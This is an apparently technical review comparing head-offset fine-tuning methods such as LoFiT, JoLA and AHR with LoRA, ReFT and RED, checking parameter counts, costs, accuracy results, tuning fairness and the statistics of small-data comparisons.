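Yin and colleagues list 2.10 million parameters for ReFT on Gemma-7B, the same as for Llama 2-7B, which looks like a copying error. Gemma-7B has 28 layers and a width of 3,072, so rank 8 in every layer gives 1.38 million. Their other entries for this model fit its dimensions. The RED figure of 229,000 also confirms that they edited head outputs, since Gemma's 16 heads per layer produce 256 entries each, or 4,096 together. Editing the narrower feed-forward outputs would have taken 172,000. With the corrected ReFT figure, LoFiT's edit on Gemma-7B is 112 times smaller than ReFT's, not 171 times.

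The number of parameters ReFT trains in a given model also varies by task, because the rank does. On Llama 2-13B, Yin and colleagues list 3.28 million parameters for four tests of commonsense, question answering and mathematics. But they used rank 16 on two of the tests, which doubles the count to 6.55 million, practically equal to LoRA's. A LoReFT count also depends on whether the edited tokens share one edit or each have their own, which *ReFT* leaves to the user. With rank 8 in every layer of Llama 2-7B and three tokens edited at each end of the prompt, separate edits would take 12.6 million parameters, three times as many as LoRA.

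Lai and colleagues report that LoFiT trains 0.002% of Llama 3 8B's parameters in their introduction, but 0.0002% in an appendix table. They tested LoFiT with up to 128 heads. Offsets for 128 heads have 16,384 parameters, which is 0.0002% of the model's 8.03 billion. The larger figure would fit only if it included the parameters trained in the selection step, which bring the total to 0.0018%. The introduction refers readers to the appendix for details, so its figure is more likely missing a zero.

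JoLA begins with a scaling vector, an offset vector and two gate parameters at every head. On an 8-billion-parameter model with 1,024 heads, that is 1,024 × 258 = 264,192 parameters, or 0.0033%, slightly more than RED trains. Yet the appendix table lists JoLA at 0.0002% and RED at 0.004%. The JoLA figure makes sense only if it counts the parameters that remain after the gates close, which would be about 125 of the original 2,048 scaling and offset vectors.

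The same table lists LoRA at 0.826%, more than ten times the 0.06% that Yin and colleagues report for their version. A common setup for Llama 2-7B, with rank 32 on the query, key and value matrices and two of the three feed-forward matrices, gives exactly this figure. It trains 56.1 million parameters, or 0.826% of the model and adapter combined. The same setup on Llama 3 8B would give 0.70%, so Lai and colleagues may have taken the figure from work on the older model. A LoRA of this size has over 4,500 times as many parameters as 96 offsets, but that ratio can change more than tenfold depending on the LoRA setup.

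The same problem affects claims about the other methods. Wu and colleagues report that RED trains 32 times fewer parameters than LoRA. For Llama 2-7B, that ratio assumes LoRA has rank 16 on the query and value matrices. At the rank Yin and colleagues used, the ratio is 16. It is also about 16 in Wu and colleagues' tests on the smaller models RoBERTa and GPT-2. *ReFT* claims an advantage of 15 to 65 times over LoRA, but in the table for Llama 2-7B LoReFT trains half as many parameters. LoReFT's advantage is at most twofold when it edits every layer and has the same rank as a LoRA on two square matrices per layer. A larger advantage requires editing fewer layers, using a lower rank or comparing against a larger LoRA.

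### AHR and newer models

Oikarinen and colleagues give exact counts for AHR and for LoRA at rank 1, the smallest LoRA possible on a given set of matrices.

| Model | AHR | LoRA, rank 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 1,200 | 307,200 | 256 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 106,496 | 208 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 672 | 286,720 | 427 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 479,232 | 416 |

AHR trains one parameter per head, which comes to 1,152 in Qwen3-8B (36 layers of 32 heads). The AHR paper's claim of 200 to 1,000 times fewer parameters covers other baselines too. The largest ratio, 854, is against AdaLoRA, a version of LoRA that moves rank between matrices during training.

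LoRA trains fewer parameters on the newer models than the Llama 2 formula gives, because several heads share one set of keys and values, which makes the value matrix smaller. On Llama 3 8B, rank 8 on the query and value matrices takes 3.41 million parameters, compared with 4.19 million on Llama 2-7B. Each layer still has 32 heads with outputs of 128 entries, so 96 offsets still take 12,288 parameters, and the ratio of LoRA's count to theirs falls from 341 to 277.

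### What the count means for cost

At two bytes per number, 96 offsets take about 25 kilobytes of storage, RED 0.5 megabytes, LoReFT 4.2 megabytes, LoRA 8.4 megabytes, and a fully fine-tuned copy of Llama 2-7B 13.5 gigabytes. Every method except full fine-tuning also needs the 13.5-gigabyte original model, so the difference between LoRA and offsets matters only to someone who keeps thousands of versions. Folding the offsets into bias terms makes them bigger, because each edited layer then needs a vector of 4,096 numbers, or 131,072 numbers in total if the heads are spread over all 32 layers.

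Training memory depends much less on the number of trained parameters. For each one, the AdamW optimiser usually keeps a gradient and two running averages, which take 12 bytes at full precision. That is 81 gigabytes for full fine-tuning, on top of 27 gigabytes of weights, but only 50 megabytes for LoRA and 1.6 megabytes for LoFiT's selection step. On the 48-gigabyte card that Yin and colleagues used, switching from LoRA to LoFiT saves about a thousandth of the card's memory.

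Most of the remaining memory goes to activations, the intermediate results that training keeps to compute gradients. Their size depends on the length of the text and the number of examples in a batch. Yin and colleagues trained very few parameters, but the long passages in BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, still forced them to cut the batch from eight examples to four on Llama 2-7B and to two on Llama 2-13B.

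A small parameter count also doesn't make training proportionally faster. Each step still runs the text through the whole model and computes gradients back through the frozen layers to the earliest edit. In LoFiT's selection step, the gradients go back through every layer, because every head has a scaling. LoFiT also trains in two rounds, so with five epochs in each, it makes ten passes through the examples where LoRA makes five, though the second round's backward pass can stop at the lowest selected head.

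The ranking changes again when the methods are compared by how much computation they add to the finished model. A merged LoRA adds none, although it has the most parameters of the small methods. Offsets stored as biases add one vector addition per edited layer. LoReFT trains fewer parameters than LoRA but always adds a little computation, because the residual stream it edits has no weight matrix of its own to merge the edit into. Merging is less useful when one copy of the model serves many tasks at once, since each request needs its own edit. Offsets still take little computation to apply in that case, because each request only needs a different set of vectors.

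The number of trained parameters is a poor guide to what an edit can do. Rank-1 LoRA on a single 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains 8,192 parameters, fewer than the total for 96 head offsets, but its edit varies with the input, while the offsets stay fixed. Wu and colleagues cite a more extreme case, in which training 896 parameters was enough for RoBERTa-base to reach 90% of the performance of full fine-tuning. LoRA on the same model trains about 300,000. A fixed random projection turns the 896 parameters into changes to all the model's weights. Used as head offsets, they would cover only 14 heads, because each head output in this model has 64 entries, and they could do much less.

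## Comparing accuracy with LoRA and ReFT

The two largest comparisons reached opposite conclusions about LoFiT's accuracy. Yin and colleagues found in 2024 that LoFiT was about as accurate as LoRA and more accurate than ReFT. In 2025, Lai and colleagues found it less accurate than both, and on one set of exam questions the model did worse after LoFiT than before training. The two studies differ in models, tasks and tuning, and the tuning probably explains much of the disagreement.

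### The 2024 comparison on Llama 2 and Gemma

Yin and colleagues trained every method on the same examples, at most 500 per task. They used Gemma-7B, Llama 2-7B and Llama 2-13B, and trained offsets at about 10% of each model's heads (48, 96 and 160 respectively). For TruthfulQA, they trained on 326 questions, chose settings on 82 and tested on 407, then swapped the halves and repeated. Every score is the average of two runs with different random seeds.

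| Model | Method | TruthfulQA MC1 | TruthfulQA MC2 | MQuAKE | CLUTRR | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | Untrained | 31.5 | 48.1 | 23.3 | 60.2 | 40.8 |
| | LoFiT | 60.2 | 78.3 | 73.7 | 91.2 | 75.9 |
| | LoRA | 60.8 | 78.9 | 75.7 | 92.9 | 77.1 |
| | RED | 60.5 | 78.2 | 71.9 | 90.2 | 75.2 |
| | ReFT | 46.8 | 69.5 | 75.4 | 90.2 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2-7B | Untrained | 28.4 | 43.4 | 18.9 | 64.7 | 38.8 |
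| | LoFiT | 56.3 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 92.0 | 74.1 |
| | LoRA | 52.6 | 71.5 | 75.0 | 91.1 | 72.6 |
| | RED | 56.3 | 76.8 | 75.9 | 89.1 | 74.5 |
| | ReFT | 48.6 | 68.8 | 77.2 | 87.6 | 70.5 |
| Llama 2-13B | Untrained | 29.1 | 44.3 | 25.4 | 64.7 | 40.9 |
| | LoFiT | 57.0 | 76.8 | 76.3 | 92.2 | 75.6 |
| | LoRA | 56.3 | 75.4 | 76.4 | 92.2 | 75.1 |
| | RED | 53.7 | 74.1 | 76.4 | 93.8 | 74.5 |
| | ReFT | 53.2 | 72.9 | 75.4 | 93.6 | 73.8 |

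Averaged over the three models, accuracy is 75.2 with LoFiT, 74.9 with LoRA, 74.7 with RED and 71.6 with ReFT. These differences are small compared with the gain from training, since every method raises average accuracy from about 40 to more than 70.

These averages count TruthfulQA twice, once for MC1 and once for MC2. Counting only MC1 gives each benchmark equal weight, and the averages become 74.7 for LoFiT, 74.8 for LoRA, 74.2 for RED and 72.0 for ReFT. LoFiT's small lead over LoRA therefore comes from counting TruthfulQA twice.

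LoFiT and LoRA differ by two points or less in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, with MC1 as the TruthfulQA score. Gaps that small could easily be due to chance. TruthfulQA has about 810 test questions, so a score near 56% has a standard error of about 1.7 points from the choice of questions alone. The standard errors for MQuAKE and CLUTRR are about 1.5 and 1.3 points. Yin and colleagues report no significance test for this table.

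The exception is TruthfulQA on Llama 2-7B, where LoFiT leads LoRA by 3.7 points. This is also the only one of the nine combinations of dataset and model for which the search selected a learning rate of 0.0001 for LoRA instead of 0.001. LoRA may really be weaker there, or the search may have selected a poor rate.

ReFT's low average accuracy comes almost entirely from TruthfulQA. Its MC1 score there averages 49.5 over the three models, against 57.8 for LoFiT, but on MQuAKE it has the best average of the four methods, 76.0 against LoFiT's 74.6. LoReFT probably does worse on TruthfulQA because it edits only prompt tokens, and the best settings found in the search edited just the first and the last. An MC1 score depends on the probability of every word in a full-sentence answer, and the edit can influence the later words only through their attention to those two tokens. LoFiT, LoRA and RED also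 act on the answer itself. In MQuAKE and CLUTRR the answer is usually a name or a single word right after the prompt, so the restriction matters much less. ReFT's low average is therefore not a reason to avoid it for tasks with short answers.

Yin and colleagues also tested the methods on commonsense and arithmetic, where LoFiT fell slightly behind LoRA and RED.

### Written answers

A higher MC1 score doesn't guarantee that a model writes better answers, so Yin and colleagues also had the models trained on TruthfulQA write their own replies to the test questions. GPT-4 judged whether each reply was true and whether it was informative. The combined score is the percentage of true replies multiplied by the percentage of informative ones.

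| Method | Llama 2-7B: true | Informative | Combined | Llama 2-13B: true | Informative | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 35.7 | 92.7 | 33.1 | 38.6 | 93.9 | 36.3 |
| ITI | 52.3 | 81.4 | 42.6 | 46.9 | 78.5 | 36.8 |
| LoRA | 64.3 | 88.0 | 56.6 | 67.2 | 90.5 | 60.8 |
| RED | 66.5 | 91.4 | 60.8 | 67.0 | 94.6 | 63.4 |
| LoFiT | 67.2 | 87.5 | 58.9 | 67.5 | 90.7 | 61.2 |

LoFiT's replies were true slightly more often than the others', but RED had the best combined score on both models because its replies stayed informative. All three trained methods did far better than ITI. The test left out ReFT, which would have been useful to include because its multiple-choice scores were weak.

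The combined score equals the share of replies that are both true and informative only if the two qualities are independent. They probably aren't, because evasive replies raise the percentage of true replies and lower the percentage of informative ones. For LoFiT on Llama 2-7B, the share of replies with both qualities could be anywhere from 54.7% to 67.2%, given the two percentages.

The judging also has a flaw. Yin and colleagues told GPT-4 to count "I have no comment" as uninformative if the question is "unanswerable", which they explained as meaning that the judge knows the answer. They presumably meant "answerable". The informativeness score is meant to catch evasive replies, so small differences in that column mean little. OpenAI had withdrawn the older judge that Li and colleagues used for ITI, and GPT-4 replaced it, so these scores are not comparable with those in the ITI paper.

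The published examples are more concrete, although they are selected. On Llama 2-13B, the untrained model, ITI and RED all identified the red liquid from a cooked steak as blood, and LoRA answered that it was most likely blood. LoFiT correctly answered that it was most likely myoglobin, a protein in muscle.

### The 2025 comparison on Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5

Lai and colleagues tested JoLA on 26 tasks with 200 training examples each, using two newer models already tuned to follow instructions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Eight of the tasks are multiple-choice tests of commonsense and science, and 14 are the domains of MMLU-Pro. The other four require the model to write text, such as a restaurant description from a list of facts or a one-line summary of a news article. For those four, the table gives BLEU, which measures how many short word sequences the model's text shares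 with a human reference. RepE (representation engineering) adds vectors computed from contrasting prompts, with no training, much as ITI does.

| Method | Llama: commonsense | Llama: MMLU-Pro | Llama: BLEU | Qwen: commonsense | Qwen: MMLU-Pro | Qwen: BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 53.7 | 40.0 | 12.6 | 78.7 | 37.2 | 14.0 |
| LoRA | 66.6 | 42.1 | 13.3 | 78.3 | 46.2 | 19.5 |
| ReFT | 66.0 | 40.9 | 12.6 | 72.7 | 47.7 | 16.0 |
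| RED | 46.2 | 37.3 | 11.2 | 71.5 | 38.8 | 12.8 |
| BitFit | 63.1 | 35.0 | 9.3 | 69.3 | 28.7 | 13.5 |
| RepE | 63.6 | 35.5 | 8.5 | 69.9 | 29.2 | 12.2 |
| LoFiT | 56.2 | 27.8 | 11.9 | 69.9 | 43.1 | 12.3 |
| JoLA | 70.6 | 47.0 | 17.1 | 82.4 | 51.6 | 24.0 |

JoLA has the highest score in every column. It leads LoRA by 4.0 to 5.4 points on the four accuracy averages and beats it on all 44 individual accuracy scores (22 tasks on two models). On Llama, though, it comes first overall in only nine of the 14 MMLU-Pro domains. It scores 39 in philosophy, where ReFT scores 46, and 70 in biology, where the untrained model scores 75.

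LoFiT's results are poor but uneven. On MMLU-Pro with Llama, it scores 27.8, against 40.0 for the untrained model, 42.1 for LoRA and 40.9 for ReFT. Its physics score is 7, below the 10 expected from random guessing. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen, it beats the untrained model but does worse than LoRA and ReFT. On the generation tasks, its average BLEU is below the untrained model's for both Llama and Qwen, but on restaurant descriptions with Llama it scores 14.8, ahead of LoRA's 13.2 and close to JoLA's 15.5.

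Lai and colleagues also report ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. It mostly agrees with BLEU, but the two metrics rank JoLA differently on WebNLG, where the task is to write sentences that express a set of facts. On Llama, JoLA has the best BLEU, 24.4 against 21.7 for the untrained model, but its ROUGE-L is 38.1 against the untrained model's 52.1.

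Lai and colleagues also tested three other Llama models, with 1, 3 and 70 billion parameters, and JoLA beat LoRA on all six tasks with each. On SIQA, a test of social reasoning, the 70-billion model scored 51.3 before fine-tuning, 61.8 with LoRA and 72.2 with JoLA. Some of these scores are hard to reconcile with the main results for the 8-billion model. JoLA's BLEU on restaurant descriptions is 26.9 with 1 billion parameters and 34.8 with 3 billion, but only 15.5 with 8 billion. LoRA shows the same pattern, so the two sets of experiments may have differed in some way that affected both methods.

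### What exact match measures here

Multiple-choice scores in this study depend heavily on whether the model replies in the required form, because Lai and colleagues count an answer as correct only if it exactly matches the expected label. In one of their examples, the model must name the right option as "answer1", "answer2" and so on. Before fine-tuning, the Llama model instead repeated the text of all four options, which was scored as incorrect.

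WinoGrande shows how large this effect can be. Each question has two options, so guessing earns 50%. The 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 2.5% before fine-tuning, which is only possible if nearly all its replies were in the wrong form. LoRA raised the score to 29.1% and JoLA to 49.3%. JoLA's 47-point gain brought the model to about the accuracy of guessing, so most of the gain, perhaps all, came from learning to give a valid answer.

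BoolQ, the set of yes-or-no questions, gives similar evidence for the larger model. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored 42.0% before training, below chance, although the older Llama 2-7B scored 77.4% untrained in tests by Yin and colleagues. RED scored 9.7%. A method that only made the model answer "true" or "false" every time would have gained many points, even if it learned nothing about the questions.

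Learning the form of an answer is useful to someone who needs labels in a fixed format. But a few solved examples in the prompt may teach the model the same thing without any training, and the study has no such baseline. The scores also don't show whether a method improves the model's reasoning or only makes it answer in the right form.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the answer is that Lai and colleagues ran LoFiT at low learning rates. The higher one, 0.005, is the lowest in the range that Yin and colleagues chose for offsets, and the other is 0.0005. With 200 examples and the LoFiT paper's batch size and number of epochs, no entry of an offset could move much more than 0.06 at the lower rate, far less than the tuned settings allow.

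These rates may not apply to the offsets. Lai and colleagues don't state which of LoFiT's two steps they mean, and 0.0005 and 0.005 are the lowest and highest rates that Yin and colleagues list for selecting heads. If someone copied the rates from that list and used them for both steps, the offsets had too little training, but if the rates apply only to selection, this explanation is wrong.

One printed example does look like undertraining. Qwen was given the task of describing a pub called Zizzi, near The Sorrento. The reference is a single plain sentence, but LoFiT's description starts with the same 43 words as the model's before fine-tuning, beginning "Nestled in the heart of the city", and differs only near the end. RED's description is almost identical too. The offsets had hardly changed how the model writes, at least for this prompt.

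But undertraining cannot explain the worst result, LoFiT's score of 27.8 on MMLU-Pro with Llama. Offsets close to zero barely change the model, so they should have produced a score near 40. The 27.8 is an average over five settings, and if two of them had been harmless and scored 40, the other three would have had to average below 20. Either some settings must have damaged the model, or the code must have worked differently from the original. Lai and colleagues do not publish the five results separately, so an outsider can't tell which.

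Averaging is a second cause, and it affects every baseline. Lai and colleagues judged it impractical to search for the best settings on each of the 26 tasks, so they ran each baseline with five settings and reported the mean. The mean estimates what a user might get by picking a setting without checking it, but not what the method can do, because it can never exceed the best of the five results. JoLA appears to have been run with one fixed configuration rather than averaged over good and bad ones.

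Results from Alderete, Betageri and colleagues (2026), in *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation*, suggest how much averaging over learning rates can lower LoRA's score. They used LoRA to train a 400-million-parameter model to label prompts as safe or unsafe, at six learning rates. Validation accuracy was 86.3% to 86.9% at rates between an eighth and a half of a commonly used value, 83.6% at that value and 68.0% at five times that value. An average over such a range would put LoRA several points below its best setting, a gap about as large as JoLA's lead over LoRA. JoLA's 44 wins out of 44 rule out luck, but a consistent disadvantage for the baseline would produce the same pattern.

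The range of settings was very wide for some baselines. RED's learning rates ran from 0.00005 to 0.06, while the rates that worked best for Yin and colleagues were between 0.0001 and 0.005. The list also gives RED a rank of 8 or 16, although RED has no rank as its own paper describes it. The list doesn't include LoRA, although Lai and colleagues refer to LoRA's "optimal" configuration elsewhere.

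In the 2024 study, LoFiT with only 3% of the heads beat RepE by about 20 points on average on each of the three models. In the 2025 study with Llama, RepE beat LoFiT by 7.4 points on commonsense and 7.8 on MMLU-Pro. LoFiT trains its offsets on the task's answers, while RepE trains nothing, so RepE's lead probably means something went wrong with LoFiT's training. On Qwen's commonsense tasks, every baseline, including LoRA, scored below the untrained model, which again suggests poor settings more than poor methods.

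The 2024 comparison favoured LoFiT in some respects. Yin and colleagues chose the benchmarks in the table because earlier work had shown that editing a model's activations could steer it on such tasks. They tuned LoFiT's penalty and learning rates for each dataset, but for LoRA they tuned only the learning rate and always used rank 8 on the query and value matrices. Alderete and colleagues cite a finding by Dettmers and colleagues that adapters on those two matrices fell short of full fine-tuning on LLaMA 7B, while adapters on every linear layer matched it. Yin and colleagues had tried adding the feed-forward matrices and found that LoRA overfitted less without them, which is plausible with a few hundred examples. However, they used the same setup for every task, so LoRA might have scored higher on a particular task with a different one.

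ReFT had the broadest hyperparameter search, covering layers, rank, token positions, learning rate and batch size. The token positions were always within the prompt. A version that also edited the answer tokens might have scored better on TruthfulQA, but it was not tested.

The 2024 result is better evidence about LoFiT because it used settings close to the best ones for each task. It supports a rough tie with LoRA on short-answer reasoning and TruthfulQA, though for models that are now old. The 2025 result is weak evidence against LoFiT and moderate evidence for JoLA. JoLA raised accuracy over the model without fine-tuning on all four averages, and that gain doesn't depend on how the baselines were tuned. It is unclear how far JoLA would lead a well-tuned LoRA.

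### Later papers that use LoFiT or JoLA as baselines

*You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) reports the most useful numbers among later studies because it reimplements LoFiT on Qwen2.5 models, the family in which Lai and colleagues had found LoFiT weak. The task was αNLI, which gives two observations and asks which of two explanations is more plausible, so random guessing would score 50%.

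| Method | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 50.8 | 66.6 | 77.6 |
| LoFiT | 72.6 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| LoReFT | 76.0 | 50.9 | 82.2 |

LoFiT improved all three models. On the smallest, it trained about 4,400 parameters, which corresponds to offsets at 34 heads, or 10% of the total. Head offsets therefore train properly on a recent architecture, so the model alone is unlikely to explain the weak scores on Qwen in 2025. However, Luo and colleagues had easier conditions because they trained on thousands of examples, while Lai and colleagues had 200.

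LoReFT beat LoFiT by 3.4 points on the smallest model and 0.8 points on the largest. On the middle-sized model it scored 50.9, which is about chance and 16 points below the model before fine-tuning, so that run probably failed. This fits Yin and colleagues' finding that LoReFT is sensitive to its settings. LoReFT can outscore LoFiT, but users need to check each run.

The other system in that study was a small neural network that computes a vector from the hidden state and adds it, so its edit varies with the input. LoFiT's edit is less flexible because it is the same for every input, but LoFiT matched the network on the smallest model and beat it on the other two, with hundreds of times fewer parameters.

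*REAL* (2025) ranks heads by a different criterion from LoFiT's, then trains preference-tuned, LoFiT-style offsets at 32 of them. It reports higher MC1 and MC2 scores on TruthfulQA than LoFiT's own selection gives. Heads chosen on TruthfulQA also improved results on MQuAKE and CLUTRR, which seems to conflict with the finding by Yin and colleagues that heads chosen for one task work poorly for others. Both findings could hold if the new criterion selects heads with a more general role. *REAL* also reports that ITI's computed vectors failed on Qwen and Llama-3.1, probably because groups of heads in these models share their keys and values.

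*AURA* (2026) adapts speech-recognition models with head edits whose strength varies from token to token. It uses JoLA as a control, a design other studies could copy. Both methods use the same placement, kinds of edit, data, training budget and checkpoint-selection rule, so any gap between them is due to AURA's extra gate. The comparisons with RED and LoReFT are less strict because those methods act at the locations their own papers recommend, so the gaps mix the effect of the method with the effect of where it acts.

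### A protocol for a fair comparison

A reader who wants to know which method works best on their own task can avoid most of these problems with the following procedure:

1. Before training anything, fix the test set, the score, the way to average over tasks and the smallest difference that would matter in practice.
2. Test the untrained model, both with and without solved examples in the prompt.
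3. Give each method the same number of tuning runs, and let the search cover where the method acts as well as its learning rate.
4. Choose settings on validation data that plays no part in the final test.
5. Train the chosen setting of each method with several seeds, drawing new training examples each time.
6. Compare the methods question by question with a paired test.
7. Publish the score of the chosen setting, the spread over seeds and the share of replies in an invalid form.

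Equal tuning effort can change the result of a comparison. Alderete and colleagues found full fine-tuning 2.1 points ahead of LoRA at commonly used learning rates, but no meaningful gap after searching the same number of rates for each. Tuning effort should be judged against all the settings a method requires. LoFiT needs a penalty, two learning rates and a number of heads to tune, so six runs cover its options far more thinly than they cover LoRA's learning rate. If the best value is the highest or lowest one searched, the range needs extending.

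Validation is difficult with little data. If a user holds back 50 of 200 examples, an accuracy near 70% on those 50 has a standard error of about 6.5 points, which is too large to detect most differences between settings. Validation loss is usually less noisy than accuracy because it reflects the model's confidence as well as whether its answer was right. Cross-validation, which Oikarinen and colleagues used for AHR, also helps. Validation examples need labels too, so a report of data use should count them. On CLUTRR, Yin and colleagues trained on 300 examples but chose settings on another 450, so the method used 750 labelled examples.

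Choosing any method's settings on the test set inflates its score. In an early search, Alderete and colleagues chose LoRA's learning rate by its test score and gained between 1.0 and 1.3 points. They calculated that choosing the best of several rates this way could add about 1.0 point even if there were no real difference between the rates. They then moved the search to separate data.

The number of seeds decides how small a difference a study can find. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation σ, and each method has n runs, then the smallest gap that a study will detect four times out of five is roughly

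2.8 σ √(2/n)

With σ at 2 points, the smallest gap that can be reliably detected is 5.6 points with two seeds, 3.5 with five and 2.0 with fifteen. The formula somewhat understates these gaps when there are so few runs. Tuning also reduces the variation between seeds. In the work by Alderete and colleagues, LoRA's standard deviation over 15 seeds fell from 2.0 points at the commonly used rate to 0.65 at the tuned one. The seeds should also vary the training examples. Lai and colleagues used a single random draw of 200 examples for every method, which is fair between methods but ties all the results to one sample. AHR's results showed how much the choice of sample can matter.

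A paired test uses the fact that all methods answer the same questions. Questions that both methods get right, or both get wrong, carry no information about which is better. Let b be the number that only method A gets right and c the number that only method B gets right. McNemar's test uses

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. On MQuAKE's 864 test questions, b = 80 and c = 60 gives A a lead of 2.3 points and z = 1.7, which is inconclusive. With b = 50 and c = 30 the lead is the same 2.3 points but z is 2.2. The accuracies alone don't distinguish the two cases, so a published table of averages isn't enough to run the test, and researchers need to release each model's answers. Luo and colleagues used an exact version of this test to compare their own method with the untrained model. It covers only chance in the test questions, for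 one trained model of each kind, so it complements several seeds and does not replace them.

Papers often claim that small edits match LoRA, but failing to find a significant difference may only mean that the study was too small. Supporting the claim takes an equivalence test. Alderete and colleagues set a margin of 2 points before their main runs and called two methods equivalent only if a 90% confidence interval for the gap lay entirely within it. At the usual learning rates, the interval was 1.2 to 3.0 points, which is inconclusive because it crosses the margin. After tuning, it was −0.75 to 0.00, which counts as equivalent. Nobody has published such a test for LoFiT against LoRA on the tasks in the 2024 table, so "comparable" there means that the averages are close.

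The procedure takes more computing than most papers use for a task. Four methods, with 12 tuning runs and five final runs each, require 68 training runs per task. Lai and colleagues give two hours as the upper limit for a run on most tasks with an 8-billion-parameter model. At two hours a run, one task would take 136 hours on one graphics card and 26 tasks about 3,500, so their decision not to tune on every task is understandable. Someone choosing a method for a single application has only one task to test. For a research paper, testing three or four tasks this carefully would establish more than testing 26 less carefully.

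## Measuring how many training examples each method needs

Almost every score in those comparisons comes from a single training-set size, usually a few hundred examples. Researchers who design head edits argue that the edits help most with fewer labeled examples than that. A data-size curve can test this by plotting each method's accuracy against the number of training examples, which shows whether one method is ahead at every size or only at some.

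### Why fewer parameters might need fewer examples

A trained edit can fall short for two reasons. Even the best edit of its kind may be unable to do the task, and training on a few examples may miss that best edit. Linear regression gives a simple picture of the trade-off. With p coefficients, n examples and noise of variance σ², the average error on new data is roughly

B + σ²p/n

where B is the error that would remain with unlimited data. A small edit has a large B and a small p. Compared with a larger edit, it does better up to about

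n* = σ²(p_large − p_small) / (B_small − B_large)

examples and worse beyond that, so the two curves cross.

The formula assumes many more examples than parameters, and none of these methods meets that condition. Even AHR trains 512 parameters on Llama-3.2-1B, and the tasks have only 10 to 100 examples. With fewer examples than parameters, many different edits can fit the training set perfectly, and accuracy on new questions depends on which one training reaches. Every method starts at or very near the original model, so a few small steps or a strong penalty will keep even an edit with many parameters close to it. A LoRA with 300,000 parameters trained for 20 steps may overfit less than a small offset trained for much longer.

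In published results, methods that make smaller edits or train fewer parameters don't always do better with few examples. At 200 examples, Lai and colleagues found that LoFiT did worse than LoRA, even though LoFiT makes a much smaller edit. In the AHR experiments described below, AdaLoRA trains about twice as many parameters as rank-1 LoRA but does better with ten examples.

### LoFiT and JoLA

Yin and colleagues measured accuracy on CLUTRR and MQuAKE at different training set sizes, using Llama 2-7B and averaging two runs. LoFiT trained offsets at 10% of the heads. With 100 examples or fewer, it was more accurate than LoRA and RED. From 300 to 1,000 examples, the three methods were about equally accurate, which is roughly what the regression picture predicts.

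With the usual five epochs and batch size of eight, training takes 65 steps on 100 examples and 625 on 1,000, so with few examples LoRA may have been limited more by the number of steps than by the amount of data. The main MQuAKE split has only 134 training examples, so any larger training sets for that task needed a different split.

Yin and colleagues also compared the methods at exactly 100 examples on three question-answering sets (SIQA, ARC-Challenge and BoolQ). On Llama 2-7B, LoFiT scored 63.5 on average, against 63.7 for LoRA and 64.7 for RED. On Llama 2-13B it scored 71.4, against 72.7 for LoRA and 70.7 for RED. LoFiT's advantage at small training sizes on CLUTRR and MQuAKE therefore doesn't carry over to these tasks. They suggest that such questions require the model to recall memorised knowledge, which may take more parameter updates.

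Lai and colleagues trained JoLA on 100 to 1,000 examples of SIQA and WinoGrande. JoLA beat the baselines at every size, and its accuracy rose steadily with more data. Its lead may come more from a better kind of edit, or from weak tuning of the baselines, than from the small size of its edit. If small size were the whole reason, the baselines should have caught up by 1,000 examples, as they did with LoFiT.

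Choosing the heads also takes data. Lai and colleagues replaced JoLA's gates with three head-selection methods from the pruning literature, and the original gates did better than all three, especially with few examples. They blame the small training sets, since one method has to train a separate network to rank the heads, another depends on gradients that are noisy when examples are few, and the third, they think, overfits. These explanations are plausible but untested. LoFiT's selection step could have a similar weakness, since it fits 131,072 scalings to the same examples.

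### AHR with 10 to 100 examples

Oikarinen and colleagues studied much smaller training sets and published every number. They used four models: GPT-2 XL from 2019, Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B. The six tasks all involve sorting a text into categories:

- SST2: is a film review positive or negative?
- AG News: which of four topics does a news item cover?
- Emotion: which of six emotions does a tweet express?
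- Web: is a web address legitimate or a phishing attempt?
- Toxigen: is a comment hateful towards a group?
- Jailbreak: is a prompt trying to get round a model's safety rules?

For each training set size, they drew ten random sets, trained on each and tested on the full test set. They repeated their cross-validation for each draw, so choosing the settings used no extra labels. Besides LoRA, they tested AdaLoRA and (IA)³, a method that trains vectors to rescale some of a model's internal activations. The table shows averages over all four models and six tasks.

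| Training examples | LoRA, rank 1 | AdaLoRA | (IA)³ | AHR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68.27 | 71.22 | 67.88 | 74.95 |
| 15 | 71.38 | 74.69 | 71.58 | 76.65 |
| 20 | 73.62 | 75.55 | 73.14 | 77.69 |
| 30 | 77.32 | 77.47 | 77.83 | 79.83 |
| 50 | 80.70 | 80.03 | 79.81 | 81.34 |
| 100 | 83.05 | 82.70 | 81.27 | 82.68 |

AHR leads LoRA by 6.7 points with ten examples and by 0.6 with fifty, but LoRA is slightly ahead with a hundred. Oikarinen and colleagues also report that other methods do better than AHR from about 300 examples. These curves fit the regression picture better than any others published.

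AHR's lead over LoRA varies widely between tasks. With ten examples, AHR leads by 15.8 points on Toxigen, 12.6 on Web and 10.1 on Jailbreak, but only by 2.7 on SST2 and 0.5 on Emotion, and it trails by 1.7 on AG News. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that web addresses are short strings with strong cues that some heads already detect, so strengthening those heads is enough. They don't test this, and it would be hard to predict whether a new task has such cues and heads.

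Part of the gap comes from failed runs. On Toxigen with Qwen3-8B, LoRA averaged 37.8% with ten examples and AHR 82.9%. This combination, one of 24, accounts for 1.9 points of AHR's 6.7-point lead. On Web with Llama-3.2-3B, (IA)³ averaged 53.1% with a reported spread of ±13.7. If that spread is a standard error, the figures roughly match six runs near 88% and four near zero. A score near zero on a task with two labels would mean that the model had stopped answering with either label.

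Cross-validation could have prevented these failures by choosing zero training steps, but it had to compare 168 combinations of settings using only ten examples. With so few examples, AHR's main strength may be that bad settings do less damage.

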